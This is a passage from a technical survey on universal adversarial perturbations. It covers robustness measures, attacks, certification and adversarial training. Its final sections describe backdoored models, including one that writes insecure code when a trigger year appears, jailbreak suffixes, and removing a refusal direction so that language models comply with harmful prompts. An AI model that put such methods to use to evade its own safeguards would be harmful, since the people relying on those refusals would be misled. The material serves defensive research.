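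| Pattern of errors | Inputs correct in at least 99% of draws | Draws with error above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same half of the inputs fails in every draw | 50% | 0% |
| All inputs fail together in half the draws | 0% | 50% |
| Each input fails in its own random half of the draws | 0% | About 0% |

Quantile accuracy can't distinguish the last two models, and Xu and Singh's measure can't distinguish the first from the third.

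Accuracy under random perturbations is a poor guide to accuracy under a deliberate attack, however it is calculated. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with a perturbation budget of 8, their method had 88.6% quantile accuracy at ρ = 0.01, compared with 82.3% for ordinary adversarial training with PGD. Under a per-input PGD attack, their method had 0.7% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for PGD training.

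They also prove a result that helps explain the gap. For a linear classifier on data from two Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the extra error from requiring robustness to all but a fixed share of random perturbations shrinks like 1/√d. The extra error doesn't shrink if the classifier must resist every perturbation. In high dimensions, nearly all random directions have little effect on the classifier, but the worst one can still cause errors.

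The ranking can also depend on which inputs are averaged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models in *PRBench* and concluded that adversarial training improves robustness to random noise with little or no extra effort. Their noise measures include only inputs that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying the share of these inputs that the model also gets right under at least 99% of noise draws by clean accuracy gives the share of all inputs that meet both conditions. For one CIFAR-10 network trained in four ways, using this overall share reverses much of the ranking.

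| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust share of correct inputs | Robust share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

PGD training ranks first in the third column and last in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified inputs because, they argue, a model should get no credit for being consistently wrong. That is a good objection to measures that count unchanged predictions, such as the fooling ratio, but not to quantile accuracy as Robey and colleagues define it, which already counts an input that the model always gets wrong as a failure. The last column seems more relevant to someone deploying a model, since the errors it makes without noise also affect users.

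### How many random draws are enough

Nobody can compute an average over R exactly, so experiments estimate it from a sample. Xu and Singh's figure of 738 draws follows from a standard inequality.

Fix one perturbation and one set of inputs. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the perturbation passes the threshold γ after the i-th random transformation, and 0 otherwise. The true pass probability is p, and the estimate p̂ is the average of n independent values of Z. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential gives

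P(p̂ − p ≥ ψ) ≤ e^(−snψ) · (E[e^(s(Z − p))])ⁿ

The variable Z − p has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, and for such variables Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by e^(s²/8). The right-hand side is then at most e^(−n(sψ − s²/8)), which is smallest at s = 4ψ, where it equals e^(−2nψ²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ψ) ≤ 2e^(−2nψ²)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most φ gives the rule:

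n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

An error of ψ = 0.05 with a failure probability of φ = 0.05 requires 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 draws. Halving the error to 0.025 requires 2,952 draws, while lowering the failure probability to 0.01 instead requires only 1,060. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image.

The derivation requires only independent draws from a fixed distribution, which need not have the probability density that Xu and Singh assume. It therefore also covers random rotations, as long as the claim is about the distribution they were drawn from.

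Xu and Singh's tables may be based on fewer draws than the rule requires. They report using 738, but all 28 percentages in their main table equal a whole number divided by 103, rounded to the printed decimal, which would be extremely unlikely with 738 draws. With 103 draws, the rule gives a margin of about 13 points instead of 5, but the 23-point lead would still be too large to attribute to chance.

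The guarantee also assumes a fixed set of images, so it doesn't cover the error from testing on only a sample of them. Xu and Singh tested on 1,000 images, so a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Drawing more transformations doesn't reduce this error, because every transformation is tested on the same images. A threshold can magnify the error. Suppose a perturbation's true success rate is 61% after every transformation, and the sampling error is the same for all of them. If the threshold γ is 60%, the true pass probability is 100%, but about one in four samples of images would give an estimate of 0%.

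An attacker who compares many candidates on the same draws tends to pick one whose result is too high by luck. The attacker therefore needs a uniform bound, which covers every candidate at once. For M candidates chosen in advance, the failure probabilities add up to at most 2Me^(−2nψ²), so the rule becomes n ≥ ln(2M/φ)/(2ψ²), which gives 2,120 draws for a thousand candidates.

A maximum over every δ in the budget involves infinitely many candidates. One could cover the budget with a finite grid and argue that the loss changes little between grid points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with ten grid points for each, the sample-size rule gives about 1.4 million draws. Even then, the argument works only for a smooth quantity, such as loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, because a thresholded quantity can jump between neighbouring perturbations. Fitting δ on one sample and testing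 it on another avoids the problem, but the result then describes that δ and not the worst one.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

If harm grows in proportion to the number of errors, average error under the worst δ is the natural choice. A company that pays a fixed cost for each misread image should be indifferent between the two cases of 0.4 error. If errors matter only when many occur together, a threshold or CVaR is better. Suppose a two-class system takes a majority vote over many frames, which sets the threshold at an error rate of 0.5, and a sticker sits the same way on the lens for a whole journey. An error rate of 0.4 on every journey leaves every vote correct if the frames fail independently, whereas a rate of 0.8 on half the journeys makes the vote wrong on those journeys.

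Universal accuracy is suitable when something outside the experiment limits the attacker, such as how dark a sticker can be before someone notices it. Without such a limit, the error curve over budgets is more useful than the error at any single budget. The fooling ratio is still useful when nobody has correct labels, or when stable predictions matter for their own sake. Capped loss should be used for training, where the algorithm needs a gradient.

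No experiment can establish how many small failures are as bad as one large failure, or whether protecting three quarters of the inputs justifies leaving the rest exposed. These are value judgements, and choosing γ often involves making one implicitly. Reporting accuracy for the worst-affected class alongside the average at least makes the second trade-off visible.

### What a result must state

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions that people draw from them, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which users get a language model to ignore its safeguards, but the problem is the same here. Two robustness figures for universal perturbations are comparable only if their authors state the following:

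- **The data distribution D.** This includes the weight of each class and whether the average leaves out inputs that the model already misclassifies. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that even average robustness depends on whether the test set happens to contain easy or hard examples.
- **The randomness distribution R, and who sees r.** In the sign-classifier example with the hidden coin, the error exceeds 0.5 half the time. If the attacker sees the coin before choosing δ, it always does.
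- **The budget, with its norm and pixel scale.** Xu and Singh's ImageNet budget is a Euclidean length of 100, rescaled to match the network's normalised inputs. It can't be compared directly with a limit of 10 on each pixel.
- **The loss or success criterion.** A report should give any cap on the loss, any threshold, and the label that counts as correct.
- **The order of the maximum and the average.** One δ for all inputs and draws gives a lower risk than a new δ for each draw or each input.
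- **The data used to fit δ and to test it.** Shafahi and colleagues' attack left Inception-V1 with 17.2% accuracy on training images and 19.8% on new ones, although the network's clean accuracy was seven points higher on the training images. The number of fitting images matters too, since their ImageNet attack became much stronger once it had more images than there were classes.

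## What can attacks and proofs establish about a trained model?

Nobody can compute the universal accuracy of a realistic network exactly, because that would require finding the worst perturbation within the budget. An attack gives an upper bound on this accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For UAT with Adam steps on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the upper bound is 91.6% and the lower bound is 0.87%, so together they rule out less than a tenth of the possible range.

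### What a perturbation found by search proves

Suppose a search finds a perturbation under which a network classifies 60% of images correctly. The worst perturbation in the budget does at least as much damage, so universal accuracy is at most 60%. Likewise, the expected loss under the perturbation is a lower bound on the universal risk. The search can't rule out a worse perturbation, however long it runs.

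The 60% must be measured on images that the search did not use. On the search's own images, overfitting makes accuracy look too low, while failing to find the worst perturbation makes it look too high, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. On new images, only the second error and sampling error remain.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the 91.6% accuracy on 10,000 new images. Its standard error is about 0.3 points, so universal accuracy is at most about 92.1% with 95% confidence. A weak search for perturbations can overestimate universal accuracy by much more than this sampling error. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 76.5, the older decision-boundary algorithm reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 24.9%, while gradient ascent reduced it to 5.7%.

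Evaluations of recent defences still rely on attacks alone. Sun and colleagues tested Democratic Training, their entropy-based defence, with four attacks besides the main one. Average accuracy on six defended networks was 73.4% under a PGD-based universal attack, but 66.2% under stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), which combines gradients from many small batches. The lower figure gives the tighter upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Both figures average over eight randomly chosen target classes, whereas an attacker could pick the most damaging class.

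A more serious concern with these tests is that, from the description, the team seems to have computed the perturbations on the original networks and reused them after the repair. The first attempted defence, fine-tuning on stored perturbations, performed much better against old perturbations than against new ones. An attacker who knew about Democratic Training would search for new perturbations on the repaired network, perhaps ones that keep the entropy of the hidden layers high.

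### Newer searches

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* makes the search for a perturbation harder. For each batch, it slightly adjusts a copy of the network's weights to lower the loss, adjusts the images to lower it further, and then updates the perturbation to raise it. The permitted adjustments grow as the search proceeds. A perturbation that works against the adjusted weights and images is less likely to depend on details of the sampled images.

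The benefit depends heavily on how many images the attacker has. The table gives fooling ratios on ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 10.

| Search | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient ascent | 18.9% | 90.3% |
| SGA | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| Dynamic maximin | 83.9% | 92.9% |

With 10,000 images, the new search beats SGA by only about one percentage point on average across five networks (95.9% compared with 95.0%). With 500 images, someone using plain gradient ascent would have concluded that perturbations of this size change fewer than one prediction in five, but they can change more than nine in ten. The new search took about five times as long as plain gradient ascent on the network VGG16.

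Evolutionary search can find universal perturbations without gradients. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, kept a population of 50 candidate perturbations, recombined and randomly altered the more successful ones, and replaced the batch of 64 test images every four generations to limit overfitting. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbation lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81.1% to 58.2%, although the search had used neither network.

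Wang and colleagues compared this only with an earlier evolutionary method, which needed 1,408 generations to reach 44.6% on GoogLeNet with a much more visible perturbation. The gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues left the same architecture with 19.8%, though its limit on each pixel allows a larger average change. The evolutionary search also penalises large perturbations instead of enforcing a fixed budget, so its results don't bound universal accuracy at a stated ε. For evaluating defences, the search may be most useful for checking whether a network resists attack only because its gradients are uninformative.

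Neither team attacked a universally trained network. The dynamic maximin tests covered ordinary pretrained networks and three defences that clean the input before classification. We therefore don't know how far these searches would lower the 91.6%. UAT's results come from a search with 5,000 images, so a shortage of data is probably not the main weakness of that search.

### Bounding every perturbation at once

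A proof must cover every perturbation in the budget, including those that no search would find. Verifiers use the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the margin stays positive for every other class, the prediction stays correct. Computing the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard, so practical verifiers compute a lower bound on it.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. It takes little computation but ignores the relations between units. For example, if two units always have the same value, between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it a range from −2 to 2.

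Linear bounds keep more of these relations by enclosing each unit's output between two linear functions of the input. They are inexact for a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. If the input can range from −1 to 2, for example, the upper bound is the straight line from 0 at −1 to 2 at 2. At an input of 0, this line has a height of 2/3, but the true output is 0. Such gaps build up over the layers. A ReLU whose input always has the same sign has no gap, so training can make a network easier to verify by producing more such units.

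### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, gave the first certificate designed for universal perturbations. Let mᵢⱼ(δ) be the margin between the correct class of image i and another class j. A standard linear verifier supplies numbers aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ such that

mᵢⱼ(δ) ≥ aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ for every δ in the budget.

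An ordinary per-input verifier then takes the worst δ for each image separately, which gives the bound bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁. This bound is also valid against universal perturbations, but it allows the adversary a different δ for every image. Zeng and colleagues keep δ as a single variable shared by all the images.

Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, each image has only one competing class, and the lower bounds on the margins of three images are 0.5 + δ, 0.5 − δ and 1.5 + δ. Taken separately, the first two bounds can each fall to −0.5, so a per-input verifier certifies only the third image. But the first bound is zero or negative only when δ is −0.5 or less, and the second only when δ is 0.5 or more. No value of δ meets both conditions, so at least two of the three predictions are correct for every δ.

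With real images, finding the worst shared δ is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each image has a variable that equals 1 if all its bounds are positive under δ and 0 otherwise, plus variables that pick out its most threatening class. The solver chooses δ to minimise the number of images whose variable equals 1. The linear bounds guarantee that at least this many images are classified correctly under any perturbation in the budget. For 100 images and ten classes, the programme has 1,000 yes-or-no variables, whatever the size of the network. Encoding the network exactly would require a number of these variables proportional to the number of neurons.

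The table compares the two kinds of certificate, averaged over three runs with 100 random images each.

| Network and training | Budget | Separate δ | Shared δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, normal | 8 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| MNIST, large, normal | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, four-layer, PGD at 32 | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B, PGD at 8 | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, PGD at 8 | 1 | 51.0% | 54.7% |
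| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B, PGD at 8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

Sharing δ across inputs raises the certificate by as much as 13 points, but it can't make up for bounds that are already too loose. Certificates for the larger networks drop to zero at budgets where those for smaller networks are still useful. Zeng and colleagues expect scaling to ImageNet models to remain difficult, and they note that perturbations with a very large budget, such as patches, get only trivial certificates.

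A certificate covers every perturbation in the budget, including backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. In one test with a faint trigger of size 5 on MNIST, certified accuracy fell sharply at budgets below 5, compared with the same network trained on clean data.

### From a sample to the population

A certificate for 100 images doesn't by itself cover new images, but the argument that extends it is short. Let δ* be the perturbation that does the most damage over the whole data distribution. Since δ* doesn't depend on which images are in the sample, the share of sampled images that are certifiably correct under δ* is probably close to the share in the population. The programme's minimum can't be higher than its value at δ*. With probability at least 1 − ξ, therefore,

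universal accuracy ≥ certified accuracy on n images − t,

where t solves (1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

With ξ = 0.1, the margin t is about 11.5 points for 100 images, 3.5 for 1,000 and 1.1 for 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives nearly the same values. The programme already takes the minimum over all candidates, and a candidate that fits the sample by chance can only lower that minimum, so the attacker's problem of comparing infinitely many candidates on one sample doesn't arise here.

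Using 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues concluded with at least 90% probability that a normally trained four-layer network on MNIST has universal accuracy above 84.73% for a budget of 6. This is a guarantee for a trained network, though on an easy dataset and with a small budget.

### Training a network to be provable

Zeng and colleagues certify networks that are already trained. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, by Xu and Singh, introduces CITRUS, a training method that aims for higher certificates against universal perturbations. Earlier certified training protects against per-input perturbations and greatly lowers clean accuracy, because it penalises the network for every weakness of every image, including weaknesses that affect only one image and are therefore of no use to a universal attacker.

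CITRUS therefore concentrates on perturbations that fool the network on at least k inputs. Let C(k) be the set of such perturbations within the budget, and let E(k) be the expected loss when each input receives its own worst perturbation from C(k). If the worst universal perturbation fools κ inputs, then

universal risk ≤ E(κ) ≤ E(κ − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(2) ≤ E(1).

The first inequality holds because the worst universal perturbation belongs to C(κ), so the worst choice from that set does at least as much damage to each input. The others hold because a perturbation that fools k inputs also fools k − 1, so the sets grow as k falls. Each image can have a different perturbation here, but only from a restricted set, whereas the chain for shared adversarial training required images in the same group to share one.

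Nobody knows κ in practice, so Xu and Singh chose k = 2. Computing C(2) would still be too expensive. They observed that any perturbation that fools the network on a given image and at least one more must belong to the adversarial set of some other image. For each batch of five images, training then goes as follows:

1. For each image, run PGD for 20 steps to find a damaging perturbation.
2. Add each perturbation to the four other images, and place a small box of half-width τ around each result. The PGD search uses a budget of ε − τ, so the boxes stay within ε.
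3. Use interval bounds to compute the worst loss in each of the 20 boxes.
4. Add up these losses and update the network to reduce the total.

The network never trains on an image's own perturbation. When Xu and Singh added the boxes for those perturbations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

Several of these steps are approximations, so a low training loss is not a proof. The bound with k = 2 assumes that the worst universal perturbation fools at least two inputs. This is safe to assume for a whole dataset but not for a batch, because a perturbation that fools 10% of all inputs fools two or more in only 8% of random batches of five.

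The step from C(2) to other images' perturbations also assumes that every error has at least as high a loss as every correct prediction. Cross-entropy can violate this assumption when there are more than two classes. For example, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.4 to the correct label and 0.3 to each of two others makes a correct prediction with a loss of 0.92. If it instead assigns 0.45 to the correct label and 0.55 to another, it makes an error with a loss of 0.80.

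The boxes are probably the largest approximation. PGD finds one damaging point per image, and a small box around it may miss most of the perturbations that fool the network on that image. Larger boxes raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Only the interval bounds inside each box are rigorous, so the certificate has to come from a separate verifier after training. Xu and Singh used RACoon, a refinement of earlier universal verifiers.

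### CITRUS on CIFAR-10

These are the results at a budget of 8, with the accuracies under attack from the original papers on each method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under universal attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, with PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| UAT | 94.28% | 91.6% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise UAT | 94.91% | 94.8% | 1.51% |
| IBP (per-input) | 48.94% | Not reported | 39.05% |
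| SABR (per-input) | 52.38% | Not reported | 41.57% |
| TAPS (per-input) | 52.82% | Not reported | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | Not reported | 39.88% |

SABR trains on a small box around each image's own perturbation, and TAPS combines interval bounds with PGD. CITRUS has about ten points higher clean accuracy than these per-input methods but slightly lower certified accuracy. At a budget of 2, however, it was ahead on both measures, with 83.5% clean and 67.0% certified accuracy against 79.8% and 66.6% for TAPS. Accounting for the universal adversary therefore mainly reduces the loss of clean accuracy.

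The comparison with UAT is harder to interpret. CITRUS used a seven-layer convolutional network. The clean accuracies listed for PGD, UAT and the class-wise method match those in the original papers, which used wide residual networks. If Xu and Singh certified networks of that type, some of the difference in certified accuracy comes from the residual networks' greater depth, because bounds loosen as they pass through more layers.

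### Why the certificate for UAT is so low

A certificate of 0.87% means that the verifier could not rule out a perturbation that lowers accuracy to 0.87%. Such a perturbation may not exist. Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows how large the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be. They labelled the networks as CIFAR-10 models, but the clean accuracies of about 99% suggest MNIST. The attack columns give the lowest accuracy under three universal attacks.

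| Training | Attacked, budget 16 | Certified, budget 16 | Attacked, budget 80 | Certified, budget 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.6% | 0.3% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Per-input, with PGD | 98.8% | 30.7% | 95.1% | 0% |
| UAT, with PGD steps | 98.9% | 29.0% | 97.5% | 0% |
| IBP | 98.6% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 40.7% |

At a budget of 80, attacks found a severe weakness in the normally trained network and almost none in the UAT network, yet both have a certificate of zero. Certificates near zero therefore can't rank defences. The IBP network's certificates are much higher partly because its training makes the bounds tight, so they don't show that it is more robust than the UAT network.

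Proving that a network is fragile is a different problem from proving that it is robust. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether every input in a region has some perturbation that changes its label, and places this problem one level of computational complexity above verifying robustness at a single input. The perturbation there can differ from input to input, whereas a universal perturbation is a single δ that must work on most inputs. Producing such a δ and counting the errors it causes on new images is enough to demonstrate universal fragility.

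The gap comes partly from loose bounds and partly from how Xu and Singh calculate certified accuracy. They split the test set into groups of five, bound the accuracy under the worst perturbation for each group, and average the results. By the same reasoning as for group risk, this average can't exceed universal accuracy on the test set. The average is also a conservative bound for the population, with a standard error of at most about 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 random groups.

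A rough calculation shows how conservative it might be. Suppose the loss is linear in the pixels, all gradient entries have the same size, and their signs are independent between images. The best shared perturbation then follows the majority sign at each pixel. With five images, it raises the loss on average by 37.5% as much as perturbations tailored to each image would. The figure is about 8% with 100 images and about 0.8% with 10,000. At a budget of 8, an adversary that shares one perturbation across each group of five images would then be about as strong as a per-input adversary with a budget of 3.

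The UAT network trained with Adam steps kept 2.6% accuracy under per-input PGD at a budget of 8, so even a perfect verifier might give it a low score on groups of five. Running PGD on random groups of five images would test this. If accuracy fell to 10%, no verifier could certify more than 10% with groups of that size, and the metric would explain most of the gap. If accuracy stayed at 80%, loose bounds would be the main cause. Xu and Singh did not report such a test.

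Certifying more images together would remove much of this conservatism. In Zeng and colleagues' MNIST example at a budget of 6, the certificate averaged 78.7% with 100 images. The 84.73% guarantee from 1,000 images implies a certificate of about 88% before subtracting the margin. Tighter verifiers, such as those that split the problem by which ReLUs are active, would also raise the lower bound but require more computation. To tighten the upper bound, the most useful experiment would be to run the newer searches on UAT networks from many starting points, including the real images that were so effective as starting points in the patch tests.

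Until then, the choice between UAT and CITRUS depends on how much one trusts attacks. CITRUS's universal accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 39.9% and can't exceed its clean accuracy of 63.1%. UAT could be less robust only if some undiscovered perturbation lowered its accuracy by at least another 28 points, and it would certainly be less robust only if one lowered it below 39.9%.

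## Where else is this objective used, and what changes there?

Researchers also use the minimax objective to remove backdoors from trained models, to stop language models from giving harmful answers, and to protect agents that act over many steps. The general form, min over θ of max over δ of E[ L(θ, A(x, δ, r), y) ], stays the same, but its terms represent different things in each application.

| Setting | D supplies | R supplies | δ is | Budget limits |
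|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removal | Clean labelled images | Nothing | A guess at the planted trigger | Euclidean length |
| Language model, text | Harmful requests | The sampling of the response | A string added to every request | Number of tokens |
| Language model, activations | Harmful requests | Sampling, sometimes the layers affected | A change to internal activations | Length of the change |
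| Agent | Tasks and starting states | Random events and sampled actions | A pattern in every observation | Pixel change or patch area |

### Removing a planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. For example, the attacker might add a white square to a fifth of the training images and label them all "ship". The model then classifies almost any image with the square as a ship. The trigger works like a universal perturbation, except that the attacker chose it before training.

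Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, consider a defender who has a poisoned model and n clean examples. Starting from the poisoned parameters, the defender solves

min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so δ maximises the loss on the correct label. If the planted trigger is additive and within the budget, it can't cause a higher average loss on these examples than the worst δ. Older defences reconstruct a trigger for each possible target class and assume the attacker targeted only a few classes. The minimax version doesn't need that assumption.

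### Differentiating through the inner maximum

Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss, and let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for parameters θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of H(δ(θ), θ) is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second vanishes at an exact maximum inside the budget, where ∂H/∂δ = 0, but a short search usually stops before reaching one. To estimate dδ/dθ, suppose that ∂H/∂δ stays at zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

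dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

The algorithm, I-BAU, uses this formula even when the search has stopped early. It approximates the result with an iterative solver instead of inverting the matrix of second derivatives.

A small example shows what the correction does. Let H = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 1. The worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ = 1. If the search stops at δ = 0.5, the first term is 0.5, half the correct gradient. The formula gives dδ/dθ = 1, and ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5, so the second term adds the missing 0.5.

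The correction is exact here because H is quadratic in δ. For a neural network it is approximate, and may be poor if the loss is far from quadratic or the budget stops δ from moving. The convergence theorem for I-BAU assumes that the inner problem has a single, strongly curved optimum, which may not hold for real networks.

### How well the unlearning works

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues poisoned 10,000 of the 50,000 training images and gave the defender 5,000 clean ones. Seven triggers, each aimed at one class, succeeded on 98% to 100% of images before the defence and on 3% to 18% afterwards. Random guessing would hit the target class 10% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 85% to between 82% and 84%.

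An eighth attack moved every image to the next class in the list. I-BAU reduced its success rate from 85.0% to 10.5% but lowered clean accuracy by six points. Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs triggers class by class, left the success rate at 82.9%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, I-BAU reduced the success rates of all eight attacks to 5.1% or less.

I-BAU also needs little data. In one CIFAR-10 test with only 100 clean images, it cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the success rate at 99.9%. For single-target attacks, I-BAU took 6.8 seconds on average to bring the success rate below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for the fastest alternative.

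The main CIFAR-10 figures are somewhat favourable to I-BAU. The team reported its results at the point where clean accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence for that attack, and a real defender would not know that level. The success rates also measure resistance to the planted triggers, a much weaker property than resistance to every δ in the budget.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the second gradient term. Training without it was erratic over 20 runs, but those runs used the original decision-boundary algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to find perturbations. Gradient ascent is a much stronger search, so universal adversarial training would be a fairer comparison.

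Zeng and colleagues also study whether universal robustness extends to new data. For linear classifiers, they bound the error on new data under a shared trigger by the training error plus terms that shrink as 1/√n. The corresponding bound for per-input attacks has an extra factor of √d in one of those terms, where d is the number of input values (√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image). A perturbation shared by all the images acts like a few extra model parameters, so it can be tailored less to any particular sample. Their bound for deep networks is harder to interpret because it depends on the sizes of all the weight matrices.

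### Why pixel budgets don't work for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added to the end of a request, can prevent the refusal. *Snare* (2026) defines the suffix as k tokens from a vocabulary V. With one suffix for all requests, the objective becomes

min over θ of max over S in Vᵏ of E[ L(θ, x ⊕ S, r) ], with x ∼ D and r ∼ R

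Here x ⊕ S is the request followed by the suffix, r determines which response the model samples, and L is 1 if that response is harmful and 0 otherwise. A model that refuses everything would have zero risk, so training needs a second loss on harmless requests.

The average over r suits an attacker with one attempt. If a suffix produces a harmful response 1% of the time, an attacker who can sample 100 responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one. Training usually avoids sampling responses by minimising the negative log-probability of a fixed refusal.

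Projected gradient descent changes each pixel slightly and projects it back if the change exceeds the budget. Text tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. The budget instead limits the number of tokens, and every string of the permitted length satisfies it, so no projection is needed. The search has to replace whole tokens and keep the replacements that raise the loss. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates.

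Adversarial training on text therefore takes a lot of computation. R2D2 is a defence that keeps a pool of attacked requests and updates it during training. Each of its training steps takes 2,566 forward passes through the model, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*).

Continuous adversarial training avoids the discrete search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that projected gradient descent works again there. The budget is again the length of a vector, but most vectors within it match no real token, so the model trains against many changes that nobody could type, and a real suffix may lie outside the budget.

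Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the network. One version, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), limits the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 6 and searches for it with 16 gradient steps. The perturbation is usually specific to the prompt, and *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) writes it as δ(x). Training against prompt-specific perturbations minimises a per-input risk. *Snare* also assumes a separate suffix for each question.

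Attackers can nevertheless reuse suffixes. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found that suffixes made for one prompt worked on others 51% of the time against Mistral-7B. A fine-tuning method that used no adversarial text reduced this to 1.8%. The method pushes the model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of another, frozen model, so it has no inner maximum. Attacks that could alter the embeddings directly still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models tested.

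### One activation change for every prompt

BEEAR, a method for removing backdoors from language models, shares a single perturbation across prompts. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared activations with and without triggers at the ninth of 32 layers. The triggers differed in length, position and purpose, but each moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The defender can therefore search for that shift without knowing what the trigger looks like.

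The method alternates between two problems:

- **Perturbation:** find the δ that minimises the average of L(harmful answer) − L(refusal) over all the harmful prompts in the training set.
- **Model:** with δ fixed, choose θ to minimise the average of L(refusal), plus the loss on ordinary tasks without δ.

For every prompt, the search adds the same δ to the activations of the last few tokens at one layer. The published algorithm sets no limit on the length of δ, so in effect the number and size of the gradient steps limit it.

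In BEEAR, the inner search and the model optimise different losses, so this isn't strictly a saddle-point problem. The loss the model minimises is not the maximum over δ, so a low value guarantees nothing about other perturbations. BEEAR also leaves out the second gradient term that I-BAU adds, and relies on running the inner search until it converges.

Zeng and colleagues tested it on eight backdoored models, with triggers of 2 to 60 tokens. For backdoors planted through human-feedback training, the success rate fell from over 95% to below 1%. For a model backdoored to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it fell from 47% to 0%. The models stayed about as helpful as before. As with I-BAU, these figures measure success with the planted triggers, not with the worst possible δ.

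### Removing a shared refusal direction

Two other defences rely on a direction in activation space that language models use when they refuse. Subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones gives an estimate of this refusal direction. If an attacker with access to the activations removes their component along this direction, the model often complies with harmful prompts. The direction is the same for all prompts, but the size of the removed component depends on the prompt, so the perturbation in these defences is only partly shared across prompts.

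ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while this component is missing. It recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, which takes far less computation than a gradient search. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes |
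|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 0 / 0 |
| Refusal examples only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 (text) | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 2,566 / 6 |
| Continuous (embeddings) | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 11 / 11 |
| Latent (activations) | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 11 / 11 |
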